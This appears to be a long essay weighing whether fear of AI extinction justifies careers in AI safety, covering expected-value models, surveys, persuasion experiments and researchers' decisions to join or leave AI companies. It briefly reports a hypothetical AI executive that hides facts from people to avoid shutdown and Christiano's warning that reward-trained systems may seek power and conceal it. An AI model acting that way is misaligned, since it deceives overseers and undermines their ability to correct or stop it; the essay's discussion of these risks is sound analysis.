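The risk cancels out, so the value of halving it doesn't depend on how high it is. When r is 20 percent, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and the future is worth five centuries. When r is 2 percent, halving it adds only one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries. Both reductions are worth half a century of human life, because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they save.

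The result is worse for pessimists when the reduction in risk is measured in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century if the risk was 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it was 20 percent. The problem remains even if later centuries are worth more. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, which also falls as the risk rises.

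None of this affects the figure of 8,200 lives, which counted only people alive now. *High risk, low reward* allows that some efforts may be worthwhile for those people's sake alone. Even in Thorstad's model, the value is large. If the risk is ten percent a century, a worker who cuts it by one millionth in absolute terms gains a hundred-thousandth of a century of human life, or about 8 million years of life across 8.2 billion people.

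Pessimists can reply that the risk may be high only for a limited time. Someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if they survived, would do nearly anything to make the weekend safer. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time they had left. *High risk, low reward* uses this comparison to explain why the length of the dangerous period, which Thorstad calls the time of perils, matters so much.

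Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) S

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. Nearly all the potential value comes from the second part, the improved chance of reaching safety. For example, suppose the risk is 20 percent per century and later falls to 0.1 percent, and an action removes a tenth of this century's risk. The action is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 of a century if it lasts twenty. (The paper's text gives 160 for the first figure, but its formula and table give 16.)

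If the danger lasts only one century, the second part of the formula becomes frS, which increases with r. In that case, believing that AI is very dangerous makes safety work more valuable, as most people would assume.

Whether the danger will end so soon is an open question. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) considers the hopes that humanity will become wiser, that rich societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. He finds that none of these justifies expecting such a large and rapid drop in risk. Settling other planets would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars. But Thorstad directs this criticism at arguments that don't appeal to AI, and he leaves open whether AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that can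 manage the remaining risks.

This version matters most to someone who fears AI. If superintelligence is both the greatest danger and the best protection against other dangers, the risk could fall sharply once somebody builds it safely. But her argument then needs a second big claim about AI, in addition to her ten percent risk estimate. She also can't ignore the risks that remain if that claim is false, because saving humanity from AI achieves less if an engineered pandemic kills everyone fifty years later. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists neglect of such background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of prevention.

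### Whether safety work lowers the risk

*Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots*, an essay from the effective altruism community, criticizes most calculations for assuming that there are ways to cut the risk by at least one percent and that people are competent to use them. The author considers even a ten percent chance for such a premise "really optimistic". In the essay's example, spending $1.92 billion saves 480,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $4,000. That would be a bargain, but the author doubts that anyone can solve such poorly specified political, philosophical and technical problems at that price, when researchers have spent a decade just trying to find out how much good deworming pills do.

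Safety work may also make things worse. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* describes several ways this could happen. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and of possible employers, which may give politicians a false sense of security. Their work can also draw more people into capabilities research. The post quotes a remark that the physicist Michael Nielsen considers the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI. If he is right, the early warnings helped start the race that many safety researchers now want to slow down. Even then, the next safety researcher wouldn't necessarily do harm, but the table's 25 percent chance of harm doesn't look absurd.

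A near-certain credence in extinction can weaken the case for trying to prevent it. Suppose a research programme halves the odds of extinction, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People with middling credences should expect the largest benefit from the programme.

| Credence before | Credence after | Cut, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
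| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

Someone who is 99 percent sure of extinction should expect less from this programme than someone at ten percent. If she is so sure because she thinks the technical problem can't be solved in time, she should expect even less. Her high credence is then a reason against technical research but not against all safety work, since she may still see a point in campaigning to stop companies from building superintelligence at all.

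*AI Safety* (2024) goes further and argues that safety measures can be harmful if failure is certain. Its example is a rock climber who is bound to fall. Giving her chalk would help her grip the rock, so she would climb higher before falling and hurt herself more. Similarly, if an AI system is going to fail eventually and becomes more powerful in the meantime, measures that postpone the failure make it more destructive.

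The argument doesn't apply if the fall would already be fatal, because it can't get any worse. If today's path already ends in extinction, delay does no harm and gives everyone a few more years. The argument also assumes that the climber is certain to fall. At a credence of ten percent, she will probably reach the top, and the chalk may be the reason she does. But a weaker version of the worry doesn't require certainty. Chalk that halves the chance of a fall but doubles the damage leaves the expected damage unchanged. A safety technique could have that effect if it prevents small accidents and so leads people to hand more power to AI.

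One can also doubt that extinction is nearly certain. In a reply to Yudkowsky, *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows from its current size and influence. This doesn't automatically strengthen the case for joining the field, because if things might go well without more safety workers, each new one has to show that she adds to that chance.

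### Whether one more person makes a difference

Her contribution depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. If she takes a job that an almost equally good candidate would have filled, her direct contribution is the small difference in how well they would do it. She adds more if the other candidate then does useful safety work elsewhere, or if the field has more money than good applicants.

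Contributions are also likely to be very unequal. If the most productive 1,000 of the 10,000 workers accounted for nine tenths of the benefit, they would each save 73,800 lives in expectation, and the others about 900 each. Most people who join would do much less than the average, although few could know in advance which group they would be in.

Some critics think the calculation is a case of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that he is telling the truth, the mugger can name a reward big enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value. Most people conclude that this reasoning is flawed, and the critics say the same about the reasoning for giving up a career for a minute chance of saving the world.

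The relevant probability is the chance that your own action averts extinction. For the average worker in the example, it is one percentage point divided by 10,000, or one in a million. A common answer is that a ten percent chance of extinction isn't minute, but that is the probability of the disaster, not of averting it. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid a 50 percent chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by chanting, for $100. The high risk of impact is no reason to pay him, because chanting won't deflect an asteroid.

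A one-in-a-million chance can be worth acting on. People wear seat belts and vote because of chances about that small. But fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds and a career takes decades, so these examples don't show that such a small chance justifies a career in safety.

If each of the 10,000 workers ignored chances of one in a million, all of them would stay at home, and humanity would lose a one-in-100 chance of being saved. Ignoring small chances is therefore a bad policy for large groups whose efforts add up. This reasoning doesn't extend to the chanting stranger, because a crowd of people paying him would achieve no more than one person would.

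This reply works only if the 10,000 people lower the risk by about one percentage point, and the critics have a stronger argument on this point. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess about the total reduction in risk, divided by the number of people. When people estimate the benefits of many projects from little evidence, the projects that look best are often the ones they have overestimated most. A sensible person would therefore discount an estimate of 8,200 lives per career, and discount it more than an equally high estimate from a medical trial. Someone with a small chance of preventing disaster may also have a similarly small chance of causing it. The mugging comparison is most convincing when nobody can say which chance is larger.

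### Whether something else would be better

*Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* concludes that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, looks like the better choice for people who care only about those alive today. Someone who accepts the second-to-last row of the first table should agree, because a career that saves 41 people is worse than donations that save 240, but someone who accepts the first row should not.

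The answer also depends on a person's skills and current job. A talented virologist may reduce the risk of extinction more by working on pandemics, even if she considers AI the greater threat. A surgeon with no talent for research may do more by paying a safety researcher's salary than by becoming a mediocre researcher himself. A capabilities researcher may believe that her current job already makes AI safer, which leads to a separate dispute about whom to work for.

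The five premises also leave out the moral assumption that people should always do whatever has the most expected value. Many philosophers think this is too demanding. On their view, a person must avoid doing serious harm and must help others to some extent, but may also give weight to her family, her talents and the life she wants. The surgeon could accept every premise, including the claim that she would save more lives by retraining, and still be entitled to remain a surgeon.

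## Whether accepting the argument changes what people do

Acting on the argument involves three steps: agreeing that the risk from AI is high, judging that one ought to do something about it, and doing it. A surgeon might agree that the risk is high but remain a surgeon because he doesn't think he ought to do anything about it. A colleague might also decide that she ought to retrain, but then put it off for twenty years.

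The best test of whether the first step leads to the third would be to change some people's beliefs about the risk and nothing else, then see whether they behave differently from people whose beliefs nobody tried to change.

### Conversations with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Thirty-eight of the interviewees were PhD students. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates emailed people cold and paid those who agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. The emails didn't mention AI safety, so they shouldn't have attracted people who were already worried. But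 usually fewer than 5 percent replied, and Gates thought those who did were friendly, sociable people with time to spare, or people who wanted the money.

Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do every job that depends on thinking, and then presented two arguments. In the first, someone tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to translate such wishes precisely into mathematical goals, so a highly intelligent system might pursue something slightly different from what its designers wanted, with dangerous results. The second argument is an example of instrumental convergence. The AI executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, and because it needs their approval, it writes them a memo that leaves out awkward facts.

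Of the 97 people, 55 called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said the same of the second. When Gates asked about working on alignment, three said they already were, 13 were potentially interested, and 35 said no. The other 46 weren't asked or gave no clear answer.

Those who said no often thought the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other interests, skills and priorities. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Others felt too far from the forefront of AI to be useful. Many interviewees assumed that governments or leading AI companies were handling the problem. Even the 13 who were interested mostly wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive to work on it.

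People who accepted the first argument gave almost the same answers as people who rejected it. Of the 37 who accepted it and answered the question about alignment work, 12 (32 percent) were interested or already doing it. Of the 13 who rejected it and answered, 4 (31 percent) were interested. However, Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments, to avoid annoying them. The 13 were therefore probably the most sympathetic of the sceptics, so the comparison could hide a real effect of belief.

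Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got 82 replies. Forty-two (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it caused them to take new actions at work.

Of those who had accepted the first argument, 45 percent reported a "lasting effect", compared with 60 percent of everyone else. A lasting effect needn't mean more concern about AI, and some of the unconvinced may have found the discussion interesting. Accepting an argument had no consistent connection with new actions either. Nine of the 47 people who had accepted the first argument reported a new action, compared with 3 of the other 35. But people who had accepted the second argument were less likely to report one than those who hadn't (5 of 46, compared with 7 of 36). Only 12 people reported new actions, so chance could explain both differences.

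Of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research, 11 answered the question about new actions, and none reported one. If they had acted as often as people who had said they were not interested, about three would have reported an action, and the probability of none doing so would be about 4 percent. But an analysis with this many comparisons will usually produce a few unlikely results by chance, so it would be rash to conclude that interested people are less likely to act.

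The follow-up had no control group, so it can't show how much of this the interviews caused. The interviewed researchers had to guess what they would have thought and done without the conversation, and AI was advancing quickly during those months, which could also have influenced them. They may also have wanted to please the interviewer, who had paid them for a pleasant conversation. A "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project.

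The two answers can still be compared, because the same people gave both in reply to the same email, and politeness probably inflated both. Three and a half times as many people reported a change in their beliefs as in their work. Gates could have estimated the effect reliably by randomly assigning half of the researchers to an equally long conversation about something else, then comparing what the two groups did.

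### Public belief and public priorities

Polls show an even wider gap among the public. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the results of a similar question asked of 3,008 registered voters. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the results of a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for POLITICO in the week after Hubinger's statement.

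| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is "very" or "somewhat" likely to destroy humanity at some point | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| POLITICO and Public First, in SmarterArticles | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |

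The polls differ too much in their wording to show a trend, though SmarterArticles treats the last figure as a sign that September's warnings changed people's minds. Calling a risk "moderate" is also much weaker than calling a disaster likely, and someone with a credence of 0.1 could easily say only that the risk is moderate. Only 37 percent called the risk "significant" or "almost certain".

Poll results are more consistent on how little the subject matters to people compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent of Americans were concerned about a technology ending the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. In an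 earlier YouGov survey, 46 percent were concerned that AI specifically would end the human race, and at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

General unease about AI has grown. According to SmarterArticles, Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026. Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, in which healthcare came first, asked about 16 categories but not AI. The SmarterArticles piece emphasizes AI's absence from the results, but that absence reflects Gallup's choice of questions more than how worried people were.

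Few people have joined protests. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through London in what PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles considers this headcount the most exact measure of the gap between belief and action, but turnout also depends on how many people hear about a march. The march also took place six months before Hubinger's warning, so it can't show how people reacted to that warning.

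More people have organised against the data centres that AI companies need. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, counts over 800 community groups in 49 US states. The essay contrasts the London march with a petition that collected more than 1,800 signatures in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped a data centre. That comparison is unfair because signing a petition is much easier than marching, but the hundreds of local groups are evidence that people will put in effort. These groups are mostly fighting over water, electricity bills and noise, not extinction.

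### Whether survey answers are convictions

Many people who tell pollsters that AI will destroy humanity may not believe it firmly enough for it to affect their other beliefs. If so, there is less of a gap between belief and action to explain.

The Yahoo/YouGov results give some reason to suspect this. Sixty-three percent of respondents thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must have said both, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile. The results for these questions also include no "not sure" answers, even though 13 percent of the same respondents were unsure whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. People with no real opinion may have picked "somewhat likely."

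Only 32 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least a fifth of respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect on them to be mostly negative. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the question about destroying humanity asked about "some point in the future", which could be long after a respondent's own death.

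A better test is whether people who say extinction is likely give AI a higher priority than people who don't. The Argument's figures allow a rough comparison. Twenty-seven percent of voters considered extinction likely, and 25 percent considered it likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent of voters who considered it likely and ranked AI that highly, or about 7 percent of those who considered it likely. Among the other 73 percent of voters, between 5 and 6 percent ranked AI that highly. The difference is small enough that it could be due to rounding.

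The fact that few voters name AI as an important issue is the strongest evidence that their answers about extinction aren't convictions, because naming an issue in a survey takes no effort or courage. A voter who sincerely expected AI to kill her children would surely mention it. But a voter who expected extinction in 500 years might not, and the published figures don't separate such voters from those who expect it soon.

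*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) attributes the lack of fear to the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it provokes. Nuclear power brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, whereas most people know AI as something that helps with emails. (In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots helpful.) On this account, people can sincerely accept a probability of extinction without being frightened by it. That would explain why so few voters rank AI highly as an issue, but so would the simpler possibility that they don't much believe what they told the pollster.

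Someone can also accept a modest probability of extinction and reasonably rank other problems higher. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5 percent. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but thought the probability would have to be higher for this to become the top priority. For them, the argument stops at the second step. This can't explain the voters who call extinction likely, since almost anyone who believes that ought to make preventing it the top priority.

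### Whether people think they can help

An efficacy belief is a person's belief that she can take a particular action and that it would reduce the threat. Psychologists who study frightening health messages have long argued that people who are afraid but lack this belief manage their fear and ignore the danger. For example, a smoker who thinks he can't quit may stop reading about lung cancer.

Gates's interviews fit this explanation. Researchers who doubted they were good enough, or who couldn't see a question to work on, lacked efficacy beliefs even when they accepted the arguments. The public feels similarly powerless. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found in a five-country survey that people saw AI and technological change as something that happens to them. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70 percent of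 2,055 British adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

Yet 42 percent of those British adults deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security. So people do act on their concerns about AI when they can see something to do. Using a chatbot less protects their data right away, though it does practically nothing about superintelligence.

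Experiments give the idea moderate support. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was possible and effective, but they still worked without one. The team found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Most such research concerns health, where people act to protect themselves, so the findings may not apply to a threat that no individual can do much about.

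An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe. The fearful message increased perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful message did more to increase support for regulation, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. This is consistent with the idea that beliefs about whether action will work affect the step from accepting the risk to acting on it, though people who support a policy in a survey may not campaign for it.

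However, doubts about whether action would help can't easily explain the polls, because voters often name a problem as a top issue even when they have no idea how to solve it.

### Leaving the work to others

Even someone who believes that safety work would help may leave it to others, because everyone benefits if humanity survives, including those who did nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

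A machine-learning researcher may think that another thousand alignment researchers would make humanity safer, but also know that she would lose several years of progress in her current field by switching to alignment. She gets the same protection whether or not she is one of the thousand. If she cares only about herself, she should stay where she is and hope that others move.

The interviewees who thought that companies or governments were dealing with the problem may not have been free riders, though they look like them. A free rider thinks that more work is needed and leaves it to others. These interviewees may have thought that others were already doing enough, and if so, better information about how much more work is needed might change their minds.

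Free riding would also help explain why people organise against data centres. A few dozen residents can stop one, and they get the quiet and the lower bills themselves. Each resident has a much larger share of the influence and the benefit than someone marching to prevent extinction.

But the free-rider problem is equally severe for climate change, and climate marches have attracted hundreds of thousands of people, so it can't alone explain why a protest drew only 300. It also can't explain why only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top issues, since answering a pollster takes the same effort whatever one says.

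Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributes to the gap between belief and action. The priority rankings suggest that weakly held beliefs account for much of the gap among the public. Gates's interviews with AI researchers suggest that, for them, whether they think they can help matters more. These researchers had just discussed the arguments for up to an hour and were better able to judge what they could contribute.

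### What happens when someone makes people more worried

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee's estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impedes its development, rose from 50 to 70 percent during an evening talk and discussion at Harvard. The increase was largest among those who had known least about the subject. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. There was no control group, and people who go to such events are hardly typical. The results also cover only what attendees believed, and people can agree that something should be a global priority without working on it.

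Climate researchers have measured actions as well as beliefs. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message of frightening facts, meant to provoke negative emotions, increased willingness to share climate information the most, by 12 percent. Participants could also do a tedious task to get the researchers to pay for planting real trees. No message increased the effort people put into this task, and several reduced it.

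Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal appeal on 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report on climate change, and others read an AI-generated letter from a person in the future, in one version their own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations to an environmental charity or support for climate policies.

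Messages about AI extinction seem to be especially bad at getting people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four of 18 messages and asked which they found most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. The researchers didn't test these explanations against each other, and they measured how compelling people found the messages, not whether they acted on them. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI.

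Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing its readers were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. The scores seem to be relative to the most effective topic, so a 14 doesn't mean that reading about extinction had no effect. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

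Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This fits Social Change Lab's argument in Waging Nonviolence (2025), which puts grievances first among the ingredients of a successful movement. But the researchers assigned people to topics, not emotions, so people who were more willing to act may also have been quicker to get angry.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether changing people's minds changes what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared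 with a chat about an unrelated topic.

Conversations that changed people's opinions more did not tend to produce more signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Informing people about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

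These correlations compare kinds of conversation, not individuals, so they don't show that a person's beliefs are irrelevant to what she does. The extra signatures from existing supporters suggest that beliefs do matter. Most people may need to believe the argument before they act, but belief alone may not be enough. If so, a campaign that only makes people more worried will convince many people but get few of them to volunteer.

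One of the eight strategies stressed the difference that signing would make. If people held back mainly because they doubted that acting would help, this strategy should have stood out, but its effect was no more than 20.6 points. The best strategy, which combined all the others, reached 23.7. The best single strategy, at 21.2 points, was to help people plan when and how they would act. Gates's interested researchers asked for something similar, a specific question to work on. But a petition takes a minute to sign, and people who will sign one after a friendly conversation may be much harder to persuade to give up a research career they have spent ten years building.

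## Why the same credence leads people to join, leave or oppose AI companies

Most of the researchers Gates interviewed kept working as before. People who do act on a high credence respond in different ways. Between September 2025 and September 2026, one researcher who feared human extinction left Anthropic, another joined it, a third joined the board that controls OpenAI, and a few campaigners went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.

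The differences between their credences don't explain what they did. Joe Carlsmith, who gave a double-digit probability to AI destroying humanity's future, joined Anthropic. Hubinger, who put the probability of extinction alone above ten percent, stayed there. Coxon, who left, gave no number.

### Leaving Anthropic and staying there

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and criticised both companies in posts on X. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also quotes his view that the final push to superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's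 Slack".

Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he expected that it eventually would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pressing ahead.

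Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no remedy. Coxon was arguing about where competition leads, and most of the evidence for that is public, so the first two complaints are less serious than they would be if he had claimed to expose wrongdoing. The third isn't quite right, because one of his posts said that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", although he didn't say who should impose it or how.

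*Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon was more specific at Stanford two months later. He proposed that no more than 5 percent of AI computation go to training new models, and that an international agency monitor chips to enforce the limit. He thought campaigners would achieve more by pressuring governments than by protesting against companies. He also doubted that his resignation had achieved much, saying, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind."

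At the same event, he told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the research. He had just left such a company himself, but his original posts had not told other researchers to resign. In them, he asked whether researchers should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or "call for different conditions", which people can also do from inside a company.

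Hubinger and Samuel Marks did roughly that. In his public reply to Coxon, Marks wrote that developers continue despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible competitors. He added that many of them "desperately want to slow down". In July 2026 he had signed an open letter in which, as Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. Marks said he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make an extinction-level outcome less likely. Hubinger said less about his own choice. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", and said in the same post that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

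The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents the split as a disagreement about the AI race. Everyone involved sees the danger and believes that stopping alone would let somebody less worried take the lead. Hubinger decided that this was a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic, but Coxon disagreed.

Their different jobs may explain as much about their choices. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if he was right about the danger, doing his job well brought it closer. Hubinger and Marks work on reducing the danger. If they left, Anthropic would presumably keep building more powerful models, with fewer worried people trying to align them. So all three could agree on every fact about AI and still be right to make different choices.

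### Carlsmith's objections to his own move

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a large share of AI safety work, and wrote some of the best-known reports on how AI might seize power. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that this might be the best way for him to help, then goes through the reasons to think it isn't.

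One objection to Carlsmith's particular job is that the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions may not help much. Building a superhuman system that follows a rule against taking over the world is much harder than writing the rule. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight, but he thinks that a system could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, and that what the document says may affect how reliably models obey it. The document could also reduce other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

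His other objections apply to almost anyone worried about safety who considers working for an AI company.

Anthropic may do more harm than good, because it intensifies the AI race and may itself build a system that kills everyone. Carlsmith thinks it does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation with unusual credibility. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but admits that this comparison could mislead, since the company's staff would be doing something else if it didn't exist. He is also wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic sacrificing its commercial success.

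He also denies that his decision depends on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. As a first approximation, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever her employer is already doing, but she may do good inside a harmful organisation if her own work pushes in a better direction. He treats the moral permissibility of working there as a separate question and mostly leaves it to intuition. He thinks some people he knows are right to work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

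Some people think the priority should be "capability restraint", Carlsmith's term for slowing or stopping the development of the most powerful systems. Companies have strong reasons to resist restraint, so it may be best to push for it from outside. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he points out that many proposals for a pause aim to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also thinks insiders can promote restraint, for example by showing the public how dangerous the models are.

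Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who care about safety, which may encourage groupthink and make the field reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith accepts that he is making this concentration worse. His only defence is that he thinks his particular project fits best at Anthropic.

A job at an AI company could also limit what he says in public. Before accepting, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He acknowledges that this doesn't remove the informal pressure to be polite about one's employer, and says he would treat losing his public voice as a strong reason to leave.

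The job might also change his beliefs, through his colleagues' opinions or his salary and shares. He published most of his main views before he joined, so readers can check whether they shift, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree. But he won't promise to resist every argument that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, since some of those arguments may be good.

Finally, outsiders may take his move as a sign that they should trust Anthropic. He says they would be partly right, because he would be less comfortable working at some of its competitors. To limit this trust, he lists his disagreements with the company. He is more worried about misalignment than he believes the typical employee is, and he criticises its past use of secret agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it.

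The second half of the post makes arguments that a protester against AI companies could make. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows, which he spent much of a year writing up, relies on either luck or having AI do the work. Without luck, people would have to rely on AI systems they only half understand to make rapid scientific progress in a field where humanity might not survive a serious mistake.

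Carlsmith also denies that cures and economic growth justify the current risk. He thinks the only good argument for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own today, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

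One reader commented that the post amounts to a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Another replied that Carlsmith might find his own answers stronger than the first reader did. More usefully, the first reader suggested that Carlsmith could instead work for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Carlsmith's answers show that a deeply worried person can reasonably work at Anthropic, but not that it is the best thing he could do, because he chose not to explain how he had compared it with his other options.

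### Joining the board of OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. In September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) gives two reasons to think the danger has become acute. AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research, which could produce superintelligence within months. Developers also train these systems to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the systems to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano puts the "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He thinks this could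 kill most people, so his figure for extinction must be lower, but his time horizon is much shorter than Hubinger's.

He doesn't think OpenAI, or the industry in general, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI "could significantly reduce risk" if it does what the situation requires. He believes that reaching an acceptable level will require governments to coordinate, but that a leading developer can do a lot without waiting for them, such as slowing down, publishing evidence about dangers and helping to write shared safety standards.

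How much he can achieve depends partly on the committee's powers. The committee can stop the release of a model, according to a commenter who quotes OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. But another commenter objected that most of the extinction risk comes from training powerful models and using them inside the company, before any release. If so, the committee's clearest power applies too late to prevent most of that risk.

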